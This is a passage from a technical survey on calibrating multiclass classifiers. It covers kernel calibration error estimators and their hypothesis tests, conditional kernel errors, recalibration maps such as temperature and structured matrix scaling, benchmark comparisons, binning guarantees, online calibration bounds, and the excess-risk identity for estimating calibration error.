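The biased estimator pairs each case with itself. Each self-pair contributes the squared length of that case's error, so together the self-pairs add the Brier score divided by n to the estimate. Here that is 0.54/250, or 0.0022, which is more than the quantity being estimated. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias, but the estimate can then be negative.

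The linear estimator uses each case only once, so with 250 cases it averages 125 pair terms, while the quadratic estimator averages 31,125. It runs faster on huge test sets, but its value depends on the order of the cases, and its standard deviation here is about ten times the true value. It would need roughly 70,000 cases to detect the six-row classifier's error half the time at the 5% level. The time saved is seldom worth this loss of statistical power. On an ordinary computer, Widmann and colleagues evaluated the biased and quadratic estimators for 1,000 cases and 1,000 classes in about a tenth of a second.

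Lee and colleagues' debiased histogram estimate also averages products of errors over pairs of different cases. It amounts to using a kernel that gives weight only to pairs in the same bin.

### From an estimate to a p-value

For a kernel that never exceeds 1, every pair term lies between −2 and 2. This alone limits how large an estimate can be by chance. If the classifier is calibrated, the probability that an unbiased estimate reaches a value t > 0 is at most

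exp(−⌊n/2⌋ t² / 8),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For the biased estimator, the corresponding bound is

exp(−½ max(0, √(nt/2) − 1)²).

These distribution-free bounds hold for any sample size, classifier and data distribution, but they are loose because they have to cover the worst case. With 250 cases, rejecting calibration at the 5% level requires an estimate above 0.44 with the unbiased estimator or above 0.095 with the biased one.

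Asymptotic p-values are sharper but only approximate. The linear estimator is an average of independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies. We divide the estimate by the standard deviation of its pair terms, multiply by √⌊n/2⌋ and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

The quadratic estimator behaves differently. Fix one case and average its pair terms over all possible partners. Under calibration the result is zero, because the partner's error averages zero given its prediction. The main source of fluctuation in such averages therefore vanishes, and the chance spread shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Multiplied by n, the estimate approaches a random variable of the form

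Σ_i λ_i (Z_i² − 1),

where the Z_i are independent standard normal variables. The weights λ_i depend on the kernel and on the unknown data distribution, so there is no ready-made table. Widmann and colleagues approximate the distribution with a bootstrap: they draw cases with replacement, centre the pair terms so that the resampled statistic behaves as it would under calibration, and repeat.

One can also keep the predictions and redraw the labels from the predicted probabilities. This controls the false alarm rate exactly for kernel estimates, as it does for binned ones.

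### Ten thousand data sets per model

To compare the tests, Widmann and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets of 250 predictions from each of the three ten-class models in the previous section: the calibrated one, the one with too many class 1 labels and the one with uniform labels. They set the bandwidth to the median distance between predictions, a common rule of thumb.

The distribution-free bounds had little power. The model with the excess of class 1 labels has a large error, but its KCE² cannot exceed 0.225 under this kernel. An unbiased estimate of that size gives a p-value bound of 0.45, which is far too high to reject calibration.

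The asymptotic tests did much better. They rejected the calibrated model at about the chosen significance level and were quite powerful against the other two models, particularly with the quadratic estimator. Consistency resampling of the binned estimate rejected the calibrated model too often, for the reason given in the previous section.

These results are encouraging for the quadratic test. They show that it can detect large errors from 250 predictions, since the two miscalibrated models have total variation errors of 0.45 and 0.71. They do not show how well it detects an error of 0.05.

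In further simulations with up to 1,000 classes, the p-values from consistency resampling became less reliable as the number of classes grew. The standard binned estimate also inflated with the number of classes, but the kernel estimates did not. However, in some experiments with 100 and 1,000 classes, the linear estimates fell into several clusters. A likely cause is that a pair's term is large mainly when its two labels match. If labels are spread evenly over 100 classes, only about one of the 125 pairs will match, so the estimate jumps depending on whether zero, one or two pairs do.

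### Networks on CIFAR-10

Widmann and colleagues also tested pretrained image networks of several designs, among them ResNet, DenseNet, VGGNet and GoogLeNet, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The calibration estimates ranked the networks in different orders, and even the two binned estimates disagreed. The p-values disagreed as well:

| Method | p-values across the networks |
|---|---|
| Consistency resampling, binned estimates | all 0 |
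| Quadratic kernel estimator, asymptotic | all 0 |
| Linear kernel estimator, asymptotic | from about 0.18 (ResNet18) to 0.91 (GoogLeNet) |
| Distribution-free bounds | mostly between 0.99 and 1 |

The quadratic test rejects calibration for every network, and its behavior in the simulation makes it the most trustworthy test here. The linear test does not reject calibration for GoogLeNet on the same 10,000 predictions, so a high p-value from a weak test is poor evidence of calibration.

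### A value without a scale

A kernel calibration error of 0.04 has no direct meaning because it is the profit of the best bettor under a size limit set by the kernel, and no one faces that limit in practice. Widmann and colleagues accept this and suggest interpreting the p-value instead. But with enough data, even a harmless error produces a p-value near zero.

The value also depends heavily on the bandwidth. For the six-row classifier, KCE² is 0.0033 with ν = 0.02, 0.0016 with ν = 0.2 and 0.00004 with ν = 2. As the bandwidth grows, all predictions become equally similar, and the kernel error ends up comparing only the average prediction with the overall class frequencies. As it shrinks, each prediction resembles only itself, so for a classifier with continuous outputs the error tends to zero. Widmann and colleagues left the choice of kernel to future research. The median rule doesn't use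 the labels, so it affects a test's power but not its validity. It can distort comparisons between classifiers, though, because each classifier gets its own bandwidth.

*h-calibration* (2025) argues that kernel methods are prone to overfitting and the curse of dimensionality because they match high-dimensional representations. Overfitting is a concern when a kernel error is used as the objective for recalibrating a classifier, but less of a concern for a test on fresh data, which fits nothing. The concern about dimension also applies to testing, since a universal kernel guarantees only that the test will detect a fixed error given enough data, and no kernel removes the limits that many classes impose.

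### Comparing models with conditional mean operators

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* starts from the view that tests may reject every sufficiently complex model, in which case the useful task is ranking them. It argues that the kernel error is unsuited to ranking because it mixes how wrong the predictions are with how often the classifier makes each one.

Its example is a two-class model with two possible predictions for class 1, 0.3 and 0.6, when the true frequency is 0.5 in both cases. If only identical predictions count as similar, the errors are as follows:

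| Share of cases predicted 0.3 | Average L1 error | KCE² | Conditional kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

KCE² multiplies each squared residual by the *square* of its prediction's share, because both members of a pair must have that prediction. A classifier can therefore lower its KCE² by spreading the same errors over more distinct predictions.

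The last column shows the proposed replacement, the conditional kernel calibration error. It is the squared distance between two conditional mean operators, one for the real labels and one for labels drawn from the predictions. Each operator represents the whole mapping from predictions to label distributions, regardless of how common each prediction is. In the example, the error is the unweighted sum of the squared residuals, 0.08 and 0.02.

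For classifiers, the estimator amounts to kernel ridge regression. It fits a smooth function that predicts label minus prediction from the prediction vector, and the estimate is the squared size of that function. The penalty on size, λ, is n^(−1/4). The kernel is the sum of a Gaussian kernel and the inner product p · q, so the function space also contains linear functions.

In simulations with ten classes, the new measure was generally the most reliable at telling calibrated models from artificially overconfident or underconfident ones when data were scarce. With more data, KCE² and a binned estimate did as well. The next experiment used trained networks on CIFAR-10 and a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.1:

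| Model | Accuracy | Conditional kernel error | KCE² | Binned L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 72.7% | 0.0301 | 0.0031 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet | 92.4% | 0.0096 | 0.0007 | 0.119 |
| ResNet | 93.6% | 0.0078 | 0.0006 | 0.100 |
| Constant | 10.0% | 0.0000 | −0.0001 | 0.000 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order on the full test set. On 1,000 random subsets of 500 images, the conditional error gave that order 700 times, while KCE² failed to give it nearly half the time. The full-set order is only a proxy for the true order, though. After allowing for noise, Vaicenavicius and colleagues found that LeNet was the closest of these designs to calibration. Two of the three accuracies differ between the studies, so the networks were not identical and both results may be right.

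The remaining experiments changed the inputs. In a two-class simulation, the true probability was 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the model's was 1/(1 + exp(−5x)). As the centre of the input distribution moved from −1 to 1, the conditional error stayed level apart from random scatter, while the other two measures clearly changed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at different brightness levels, the conditional error was always lower for a vision transformer than for a ResNet, but which model had the lower KCE² depended on the brightness.

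This stability is not always desirable. Someone who acts on predictions suffers more from an error in 90% of cases than from the same error in 10%, and the average L1 error reflects that. The conditional error makes more sense when the mix of cases is arbitrary or will change. The paper's example is a hiring model, whose measured calibration would otherwise depend on whom the company interviewed.

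A shift in the inputs can also change r, because r averages over all inputs that share a prediction and the mix of those inputs may change. This cannot happen in the two-class simulation, where every input has a different prediction, but for darkened photographs it is an assumption that r stays the same.

The penalty λ also brings back some dependence on how common each prediction is. With 1,000 cases, λ is about 0.18, and in the two-prediction example the fitted residual at a prediction with a 10% share shrinks to 36% of its true size. Without noise, the estimate would be about 0.024 when 10% of cases have a prediction of 0.3 and about 0.058 when 90% do, although the true value is 0.10 in both cases.

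The paper offers the measure only for ranking, because the measure's distribution under calibration is hard to derive. One could simulate that distribution by redrawing the labels. This would take little computation, because the computationally intensive matrix inverse depends only on the predictions and would not need to be recomputed for each redraw.

### Newer tests and software

*Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2019 measure extends beyond classification. The extended test compares real pairs of prediction and outcome with pairs whose outcome is drawn from the prediction. This requires expectations over predicted outcomes, which are short sums for class labels but can be intractable for continuous outcomes. The paper's new test avoids these expectations by using the slope of the predicted log density. Class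 labels have no such slope, so the new test does not apply to classifiers.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether some mixture of the predictions from a collection of classifiers is strongly calibrated. A neural network learns the mixing weights, which may vary with the input, on separate data. The test then redraws labels from the mixed predictions. In simulations with ten classifiers, ten classes and 400 test cases, the linear kernel estimator gave unreliable results and low power. A related kernel estimator that averages over all pairs did not have this problem, which suggests that the cause is the pairs the linear estimator discards.

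Widmann published Julia packages alongside the 2019 paper. For R, *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (Marinho, 2026) documents the package probcal, whose version 0.2.0 appeared in July 2026. Its function `skce()` computes all three estimators, and `cal_test()` tests strong calibration by default when given a matrix of class probabilities. The default test uses the quadratic estimator and approximates its distribution by assigning random signs to the centred pair terms 999 times. The other option uses the linear estimator with its normal approximation.

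The default bandwidth in probcal is 0.2, but Marinho recommends the median rule for whole vectors, and users have to request it. The package also measures the distance between predictions by Euclidean length instead of total variation. With a bandwidth of 0.2, this changes the similarity for the pair at the start of this section from 0.37 to 0.24, and the pair term from −0.103 to −0.068. Values from probcal are therefore not comparable with those from the 2019 experiments, even at the same bandwidth.

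## Recalibrating the whole probability vector

We can correct a miscalibrated classifier's output without changing the classifier. The ideal correction replaces each prediction p with r(p), the label distribution among the inputs that receive p. Since r is unknown, researchers approximate it with a recalibration map g, which they fit to labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and report g(f(X)) instead of the classifier's output f(X). These held-out examples are usually scarce because most of the data went into training, so g has to come from a limited family of functions.

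A low calibration error after this step does not show that the map is any good, since a constant map that always outputs the overall class frequencies achieves one too. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, therefore judge a map by how much it lowers a proper loss on test data:

improvement = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)].

A recalibration map can lower a proper loss only by improving calibration. It cannot lower the part of the loss that remains after perfect recalibration, and it raises that part if it destroys information by merging different predictions. The total loss falls only when the gain from calibration exceeds this increase. On the six-row classifier it does not, and the constant map raises the Brier score from 0.54 to 0.667.

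Something similar happened in CalArena on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One method corrected each class's probability separately, using ten bins with equal numbers of images. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 74 points, probably because the bins were too large for so many classes. If the classes are equally common, each makes up 0.1% of the images. The top bin for a class holds 10% of the images, so at most 1% of the images in it can belong to that class. On average, an image falls into the top bins of 100 classes, and the correction hardly distinguishes between these classes.

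### From one parameter to a million

The most common maps work on the logarithms of the probabilities, z_k = ln p_k, and turn the result back into probabilities with the softmax function:

softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Temperature scaling divides every logarithm by the same number T and outputs softmax(z/T). With T = 2, the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). A T above 1 makes predictions less confident and a T below 1 makes them more confident, but the order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier a_k and offset b_k, and replaces z_k with a_k z_k + b_k. Matrix scaling outputs

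softmax(W z + b),

where W is a K × K matrix. The corrected probability of "cat" can then depend on how much probability the classifier gave to "dog".

| Map | Parameters | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | 110 | 1,001,000 |
| Quadratic map | K³ + K² + K | 1,110 | 1,001,001,000 |

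The usual way to fit these maps is to minimise the log loss on the calibration examples. This problem is convex (for temperature scaling, in 1/T), so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Dirichlet calibration has the same formula as matrix scaling but derives it from the assumption that, for each class k, the prediction vectors for cases of that class follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to Π_j p_j^(α_kj − 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given p is proportional to this density times the frequency of class k. The logarithm of that product is a weighted sum of the ln p_j plus a constant, which is row k of W z + b. In practice, the method also penalises large offsets and large off-diagonal entries of W.

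Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, derive the correction for another idealised case, in which the inputs in each class follow a multivariate bell curve and the classifier is a softmax regression. Matrix scaling is enough when all the classes have the same spread. When the spreads differ, the exact correction also needs squares and products of the logarithms, which gives the quadratic map in the table. Berta and colleagues did not fit this map to problems with many classes because it has too many parameters.

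Data are not the only limitation. None of these maps can repair the six-row classifier, even with unlimited data. Let Y_k be 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. If we start from the matrix map that leaves every prediction unchanged, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to the entry W_kj is

E[(f_k(X) − Y_k) ln f_j(X)].

For any class j, the six rows form three pairs with the same f_j, and the two residuals in each pair sum to zero. Every slope is therefore zero, including those for the offsets. Because the problem is convex, no matrix map improves on leaving the predictions unchanged. Temperature and vector scaling are special cases of the matrix map, so they do not help either. The quadratic map fails for a similar reason.

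### Correcting one class at a time

One-vs-rest correction turns a problem with K classes into K two-class problems. For each class k, it fits a function g_k that maps p_k to the frequency of that class. It then divides the K corrected numbers by their sum so that they add up to one. Any two-class method can be used to fit g_k, including isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function.

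Since each g_k uses only one entry of the vector, the best it can do is make that entry match its class frequency. The six-row classifier already meets this requirement, so one-vs-rest correction leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the sum can also undo the correction. Here are two equally common predictions, with unlimited data for fitting:

| Prediction | Actual distribution | Corrected class by class | After dividing by the sum |
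|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.500, 0.167) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.500, 0.125, 0.375) |

Class 1 has a probability of 0.5 in both rows, so its corrected value is 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. The corrected values add up to 1.2 in the upper row and 0.8 in the lower one. Dividing each row by its sum leaves all six probabilities wrong. The classifier is no longer even class-wise calibrated, because class 1 now has a probability of 0.333 where it occurs 20% of the time and 0.5 where it occurs 60% of the time.

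### Penalising the extra parameters

Matrix scaling can correct more than temperature scaling, but with few examples it fits their noise. Structured matrix scaling is an attempt to get the benefit without the harm. It applies temperature scaling first, which brings the predictions of different classifiers to a common scale. It then fits a matrix map whose W is the identity matrix plus a diagonal part v and an off-diagonal part M. With N calibration examples, it minimises the average log loss plus

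λ_b (K^ρ / N^τ) ‖b‖ + λ_v (K^ρ / N^τ) ‖v‖ + λ_M ((K(K−1))^ρ / N^τ) ‖M‖.

The constants λ, ρ and τ have fixed default values. The penalty on each group of parameters grows with the size of the group and shrinks as the number of examples increases. When data are scarce, the penalties push b, v and M towards zero, which leaves plain temperature scaling. The off-diagonal part has the most parameters, so its penalty grows fastest with the number of classes.

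Berta and colleagues compared the maps on stored predictions from seven kinds of model on 65 tabular datasets, with three splits of each dataset, or 1,365 experiments in all. The table shows the average change in test log loss, where negative numbers are improvements:

| Map | No penalty | Structured penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | not applicable |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0174 |
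| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | −0.0210 |

Each increase in flexibility made the average result worse without a penalty, but improved it with the structured penalty. Unpenalized matrix scaling raised the log loss on almost half the datasets. Dirichlet calibration's result was −0.0089, but it used a single fixed penalty, whereas its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset.

For image networks, how well the unpenalised matrix map worked depended heavily on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, where the map has 110 parameters, the unpenalised version did nearly as well as the structured one for most of the five networks. On CIFAR-100, where the map has 10,100 parameters because there are 100 classes, the unpenalised version raised the log loss by 8 to 38, while the structured version lowered it by 0.27 to 0.97 for the same networks. A single temperature was clearly not flexible enough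 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.023 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.080.

### The CalArena benchmark

CalArena compares many more methods on a wider range of models. It contains 1,791 experiments, of which 632 have more than two classes. An experiment is one trained model on one dataset, with stored predictions for two sets of examples. Berta and colleagues fit each map on one set and measure its effect on the other, using fixed default settings for nearly all methods. The multi-class experiments come in four groups: classical models on tabular data, newer tabular models (including pretrained "foundation" models), image networks on small and medium-sized problems, and image networks on ImageNet. The table gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100:

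| Map | Classical tabular (520) | Newer tabular (84) | Images (20) | ImageNet (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | not run |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | not run |
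| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | not run |
| Isotonic regression, one-vs-rest | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Ten equal-count bins, one-vs-rest | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

Structured matrix scaling has the best overall record. On the 20 image experiments, it beat almost 95% of the competing methods on average. It was too slow to fit on ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling did best there. It averages the temperature-scaled vector, the original vector and the uniform vector, with fitted weights.

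The benefit varies far more between groups of models than between the better recalibration maps. For the newer tabular models, the best average improvement was 0.03 on the table's scale, with a margin of error of 0.05. Either these models were already close to calibration or none of the maps can correct the kind of errors they make. The ranking of the maps also depends on the number of classes. On classical tabular problems with three classes, a one-vs-rest method that fits smooth curves (splines) won more often than structured matrix scaling, but it lost this advantage as the comparison expanded to problems with more classes.

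Recalibration methods that use bins often reduced the binned confidence error while making the Brier score worse. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison that reports only the binned error.

The group that runs the benchmark also invented the winning method, and the classical tabular predictions come from the same repository as the group's earlier experiments. The group has released the predictions and code, so others can check the ranking. A more basic limitation is that an improvement in the Brier score does not measure how much miscalibration is left, although Berta and colleagues use such improvements in *V-ECE* to estimate the size of the original error.

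### What binning can guarantee

With unlimited data, a parametric map converges to the best member of its family, which may be far from r. Binning the simplex, by contrast, can guarantee approximate strong calibration whatever the data distribution. This method fixes the bins in advance, computes the class frequencies of the calibration examples in each bin, and outputs those frequencies for every future prediction that falls there. By the theorem in the opening section, using the *true* class frequencies of the bins would give a strongly calibrated classifier, so the only error comes from estimating them.

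The size of this error follows from the variance of a proportion. In a bin with N_b examples, the estimated frequency of class k has a standard deviation of √(π_k(1 − π_k)/N_b), where π_k is the true frequency. Adding up the classes bounds the expected L1 distance by √((K − 1)/N_b). Averaging over B bins, each of which receives roughly its expected share of N examples, bounds the expected total variation error by about

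½ √((K − 1) B / N).

With three classes, 100 bins and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.07. With ten classes, 512 bins (one cut per free probability) and the same number of examples, it is 0.34. Lowering the ten-class bound to 0.05 would take about 460,000 examples.

Using fewer bins tightens the guarantee but discards more information. If we divide the triangle for the six-row classifier into four bins, the corrected classifier outputs (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With unlimited data, this classifier is strongly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.56, up from 0.54 before the correction. Six bins, one for each vector, would lower the score to 0.52.

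*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes the same trade-off. Recalibration by binning needs no assumptions about the form of the distribution, but its guarantees weaken as the number of classes grows. For problems with many classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer to predict a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. If a pandemic makes one disease more common, for example, the class frequencies in every bin change. They correct for this by reweighting the classes, with weights estimated from unlabelled cases in the new population.

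Gupta and Ramdas consider strong calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, so they target weaker forms of calibration that reduce to two-class problems. For top-label calibration, they separate the calibration examples by predicted class and then bin each group by confidence, so the bins divide a line segment instead of a simplex. This method has a guarantee that holds for any data distribution, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it gave lower top-label calibration errors than temperature scaling. Another approach, used mainly for requirements weaker than strong calibration, is to audit the predictor repeatedly and correct each violation found.

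### Forecasting against any sequence of outcomes

So far, the calibration examples and the future cases have come from a fixed distribution. In the sequential version of the problem, a forecaster announces a probability vector each day, sees the outcome and moves on, and the outcomes may follow any pattern at all. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method may even choose them. After T days, the average error is

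(1/T) Σ_p ‖ Σ_{t: p_t = p} (p − Y_t) ‖₁,

where p_t is the forecast on day t, Y_t is the one-hot outcome and the outer sum runs over the distinct forecasts. The forecaster is ε-calibrated if this average is at most ε.

A forecaster who follows a predictable rule cannot stay calibrated against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. If the adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Calibration is possible only if the forecaster randomizes and the adversary fixes each outcome before seeing the forecast.

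Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that random forecasts can achieve calibration. The classical methods choose from a fine grid of vectors, so the number of days they need grows exponentially with the number of classes. Some researchers conjectured that this was unavoidable. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, proved otherwise, and Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, improved the bound:

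| Method | Days sufficient for ε-calibration |
|---|---|
| Grid of forecasts | (1/ε)^O(K) |
| Peng | K^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Fishelson and Mohri | K^O(1/ε) |

Here O hides a constant factor, and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. For any fixed ε, the two newer bounds are polynomial in K. Peng also proved that the exponent must grow roughly like log(1/ε), so no method can be polynomial in both K and 1/ε. When there are few classes and ε is very small, the grid still has the better bound.

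Peng's forecaster consists of L simpler forecasters and picks one at random each day. The first divides the whole period into H equal parts and, during each part, uses the class frequencies from the earlier parts as its forecast. Each later forecaster does the same within each part of the one before it.

Any one of these forecasters can do badly, because the frequencies may change from one part to the next. But when the frequencies change, their average entropy within the parts is lower than their entropy over the whole interval, and this drop roughly bounds the forecaster's KL error. Entropy is between 0 and ln K, so the drops at all levels add up to at most ln K. The average KL error is therefore at most about (ln K)/L. Setting L = (ln K)/ε² makes this bound ε², and since the L1 distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence, the average L1 error is at most proportional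 to ε.

Fishelson and Mohri's method is even simpler. After each day, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all the outcomes so far, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. If the first three outcomes are class 1, class 2 and class 2, the third stored vector gives class 1 a probability of 3/23 and class 2 a probability of 20/23. On the fourth day, the forecaster repeats one of the three stored vectors, choosing the newest with probability 15/23, the middle one with probability 5/23 and the oldest with probability 3/23. Each stored vector therefore averages earlier outcomes and is tested on later ones, with weights that shrink in nearly the same way in both directions from the day it was stored. Fishelson and Mohri prove that if the sequence is long enough, the weighted averages of the earlier and later outcomes must be close for most stored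 vectors.

The proofs require far too many days for any practical use. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the settings in Peng's proof require more than 10^900 days, and even then guarantee only that the average L1 error is at most 0.5. In Fishelson and Mohri's proof, the number of days is exp(18γ/ε), where γ grows at most logarithmically with the number of classes. If γ were 1, an ε of 0.1 would require about 10^78 days. These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods may do much better on ordinary sequences.

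Both methods forecast from past outcomes alone, without using any input, so they can be calibrated and still be poor at telling one case from another.

The success of sequential forecasters does not make it easier to test a given classifier. A sequential forecaster chooses which vectors to announce, so it can repeat the same ones until each has many recorded outcomes. Someone testing an existing classifier cannot choose the vectors, and a neural network may never output the same one twice.

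## Estimating the error from a fitted recalibration map

A recalibration map estimates r, so a fitted map also provides estimates of the original classifier's calibration error. One estimate is the average distance the map moves the predictions. Another is the amount by which the map lowers a loss on fresh data. The first tends to be too high and the second too low, even when both use the same map.

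### Averaging the distance to a fitted map

A plug-in estimate fits a map ĝ to the test data and returns

(1/n) Σ_i d(f(x_i), ĝ(f(x_i))).

Lane places such measures in a "kernel or fitted-curve" family, separate from the bin-based one, but the two are closely related. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, prove for two classes that the binned estimate is also a plug-in estimate. Their argument also works for whole vectors. Suppose the map can add one fixed vector to all the predictions in a bin. The vector that minimises the Brier score is ȳ_b − f̄_b, the class frequencies minus the average prediction, which is exactly the gap that the histogram estimate measures. The number of bins is therefore a setting of a fitted model, and Kängsepp and colleagues choose it by cross-validation.

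They give two reasons why people may have hesitated to measure calibration with a map fitted on the test set: the map fits the noise in the labels, and r may not belong to the chosen family of maps. A richer family is more likely to contain r, but it also fits more of the noise.

As with bins, noise in the fit can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. For the squared distance, this noise increases the expected estimate at each prediction by the variance of ĝ, summed over the classes.

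### Dirichlet kernels

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate r at each test prediction by a weighted average of the other cases' one-hot labels:

ĝ(f(x_j)) = Σ_{i≠j} k(f(x_j); f(x_i)) y_i / Σ_{i≠j} k(f(x_j); f(x_i)).

The weight k(p; u) is the density at p of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters u_1/h + 1, ..., u_K/h + 1:

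k(p; u) = C(u) Π_k p_k^(u_k/h),

where C(u) makes the density integrate to one. The density is highest at p = u and becomes narrower as the bandwidth h shrinks. It also puts no weight outside the simplex, as a bell curve would. With h = 0.1, a case with the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a weight of about 14 in the average for an identical prediction and about 1.6 in the average for (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The estimate of the L1 error is the average of Σ_k |ĝ_k − f_k| over the test cases.

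Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true error if the predictions have a Lipschitz density on the simplex and the bandwidth shrinks to zero as the test set grows. Trained classifiers may not satisfy the density condition, because their predictions tend to cluster near the corners. The Dirichlet distribution that Widmann and colleagues used to simulate ten-class predictions, with all parameters equal to 0.1, has infinite density along the edges.

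The paper also states that the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n and its bias like 1/n, or 1/n² with a further correction. These rates do not depend on the number of classes, but the argument for them treats the kernel as fixed. With a fixed bandwidth, the estimate converges to a smoothed version of the calibration error. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier outputs the six vectors of the six-row classifier equally often. With bandwidth h = 0.1 and unlimited data, its estimated L1 error is about 0.064, because the average at each vector includes labels from its neighbours. Shrinking h removes this error but leaves fewer cases with substantial weight, so the estimate becomes noisier.

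Popordanoska and colleagues choose h by trying a list of values and keeping the one under which each prediction is most likely given the others. This rule uses only the predictions, so it adapts to where they lie but not to how quickly r changes. Computing the estimate requires a weight for every pair of cases, or about 100 million weights for 10,000 cases. The estimate is differentiable, so it can also be used as a penalty during training, where the pairs come from one small batch at a time.

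In simulations with four and eight classes, the kernel estimate converged to the true error, while binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 cases. The simulated miscalibration came from a single temperature, so r was very smooth, which favours any method that averages over neighbours.

The results on real images are harder to interpret. Temperature scaling raised the estimated L1 error of 11 of the 12 networks trained with ordinary log loss. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.133 to 0.170. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling does little to improve calibration in the strict sense. That may be right, but noise could produce the same pattern. If temperature scaling makes predictions less confident, those predictions imply that the labels are less predictable, and the earlier comparison of LeNet with DenseNet showed that unconfident predictions can account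 for much of a raw estimate.

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, extend the kernel method to every proper loss, including log loss. They point out that one can estimate the calibration error by estimating the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration and subtracting it from the classifier's average loss. They estimate the remaining loss as the average entropy of ĝ. Because entropy is concave, noise in ĝ lowers this average in expectation, so the estimated calibration error is again too high.

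### Scoring the map on held-out labels

The remedy is to score ĝ on labels that played no part in fitting it. Let ℓ be a proper loss and g any map. By the earlier split of a proper loss, the expected loss from reporting g(p) among the cases with prediction p is the extra loss D(g(p), r(p)) plus the entropy of r(p), which does not depend on g. Leaving the predictions alone is the special case g(p) = p. Subtracting one case from the other cancels the entropy, and averaging over predictions gives

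E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)] = E[D(f(X), r(f(X)))] − E[D(g(f(X)), r(f(X)))].

The left side is the improvement that CalArena used to judge recalibration maps. On the right, the first term is the calibration error and the second is the map's own distance from r. The second term is never negative, and it is zero when g = r, so

calibration error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − min over g of E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)].

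Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved this for any number of classes in *Rethinking Early Stopping* and proposed using it to estimate the error. It is called the excess-risk identity, where "risk" means expected loss. Kängsepp and colleagues had already proved the preceding equation for two classes, separately at each prediction.

The identity turns the hard problem of estimating the calibration error into an ordinary prediction problem. We fit a recalibration map that predicts the label from f(X) and measure how much it lowers the loss. Any map gives a lower bound on the calibration error, because no map can lower the expected loss by more than that error.

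The bound fails if we evaluate the map on the cases we fitted it to. When every prediction is different, a flexible map can send each one to its case's label and reduce the loss to zero. A calibrated classifier with a Brier score of 0.54 would then appear to have a squared calibration error of 0.54. If we fit the map on other data, it is independent of the labels we evaluate it on. Any map we might fit then has an expected improvement on fresh cases of at most the calibration error, so the average over possible fits is also within that limit.

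Cross-validation makes better use of a small test set. We split the set into five parts, for example, fit a map on four, evaluate it on the fifth and rotate. This scores each case with a map fitted without its label, and the average is still a lower bound on the error in expectation.

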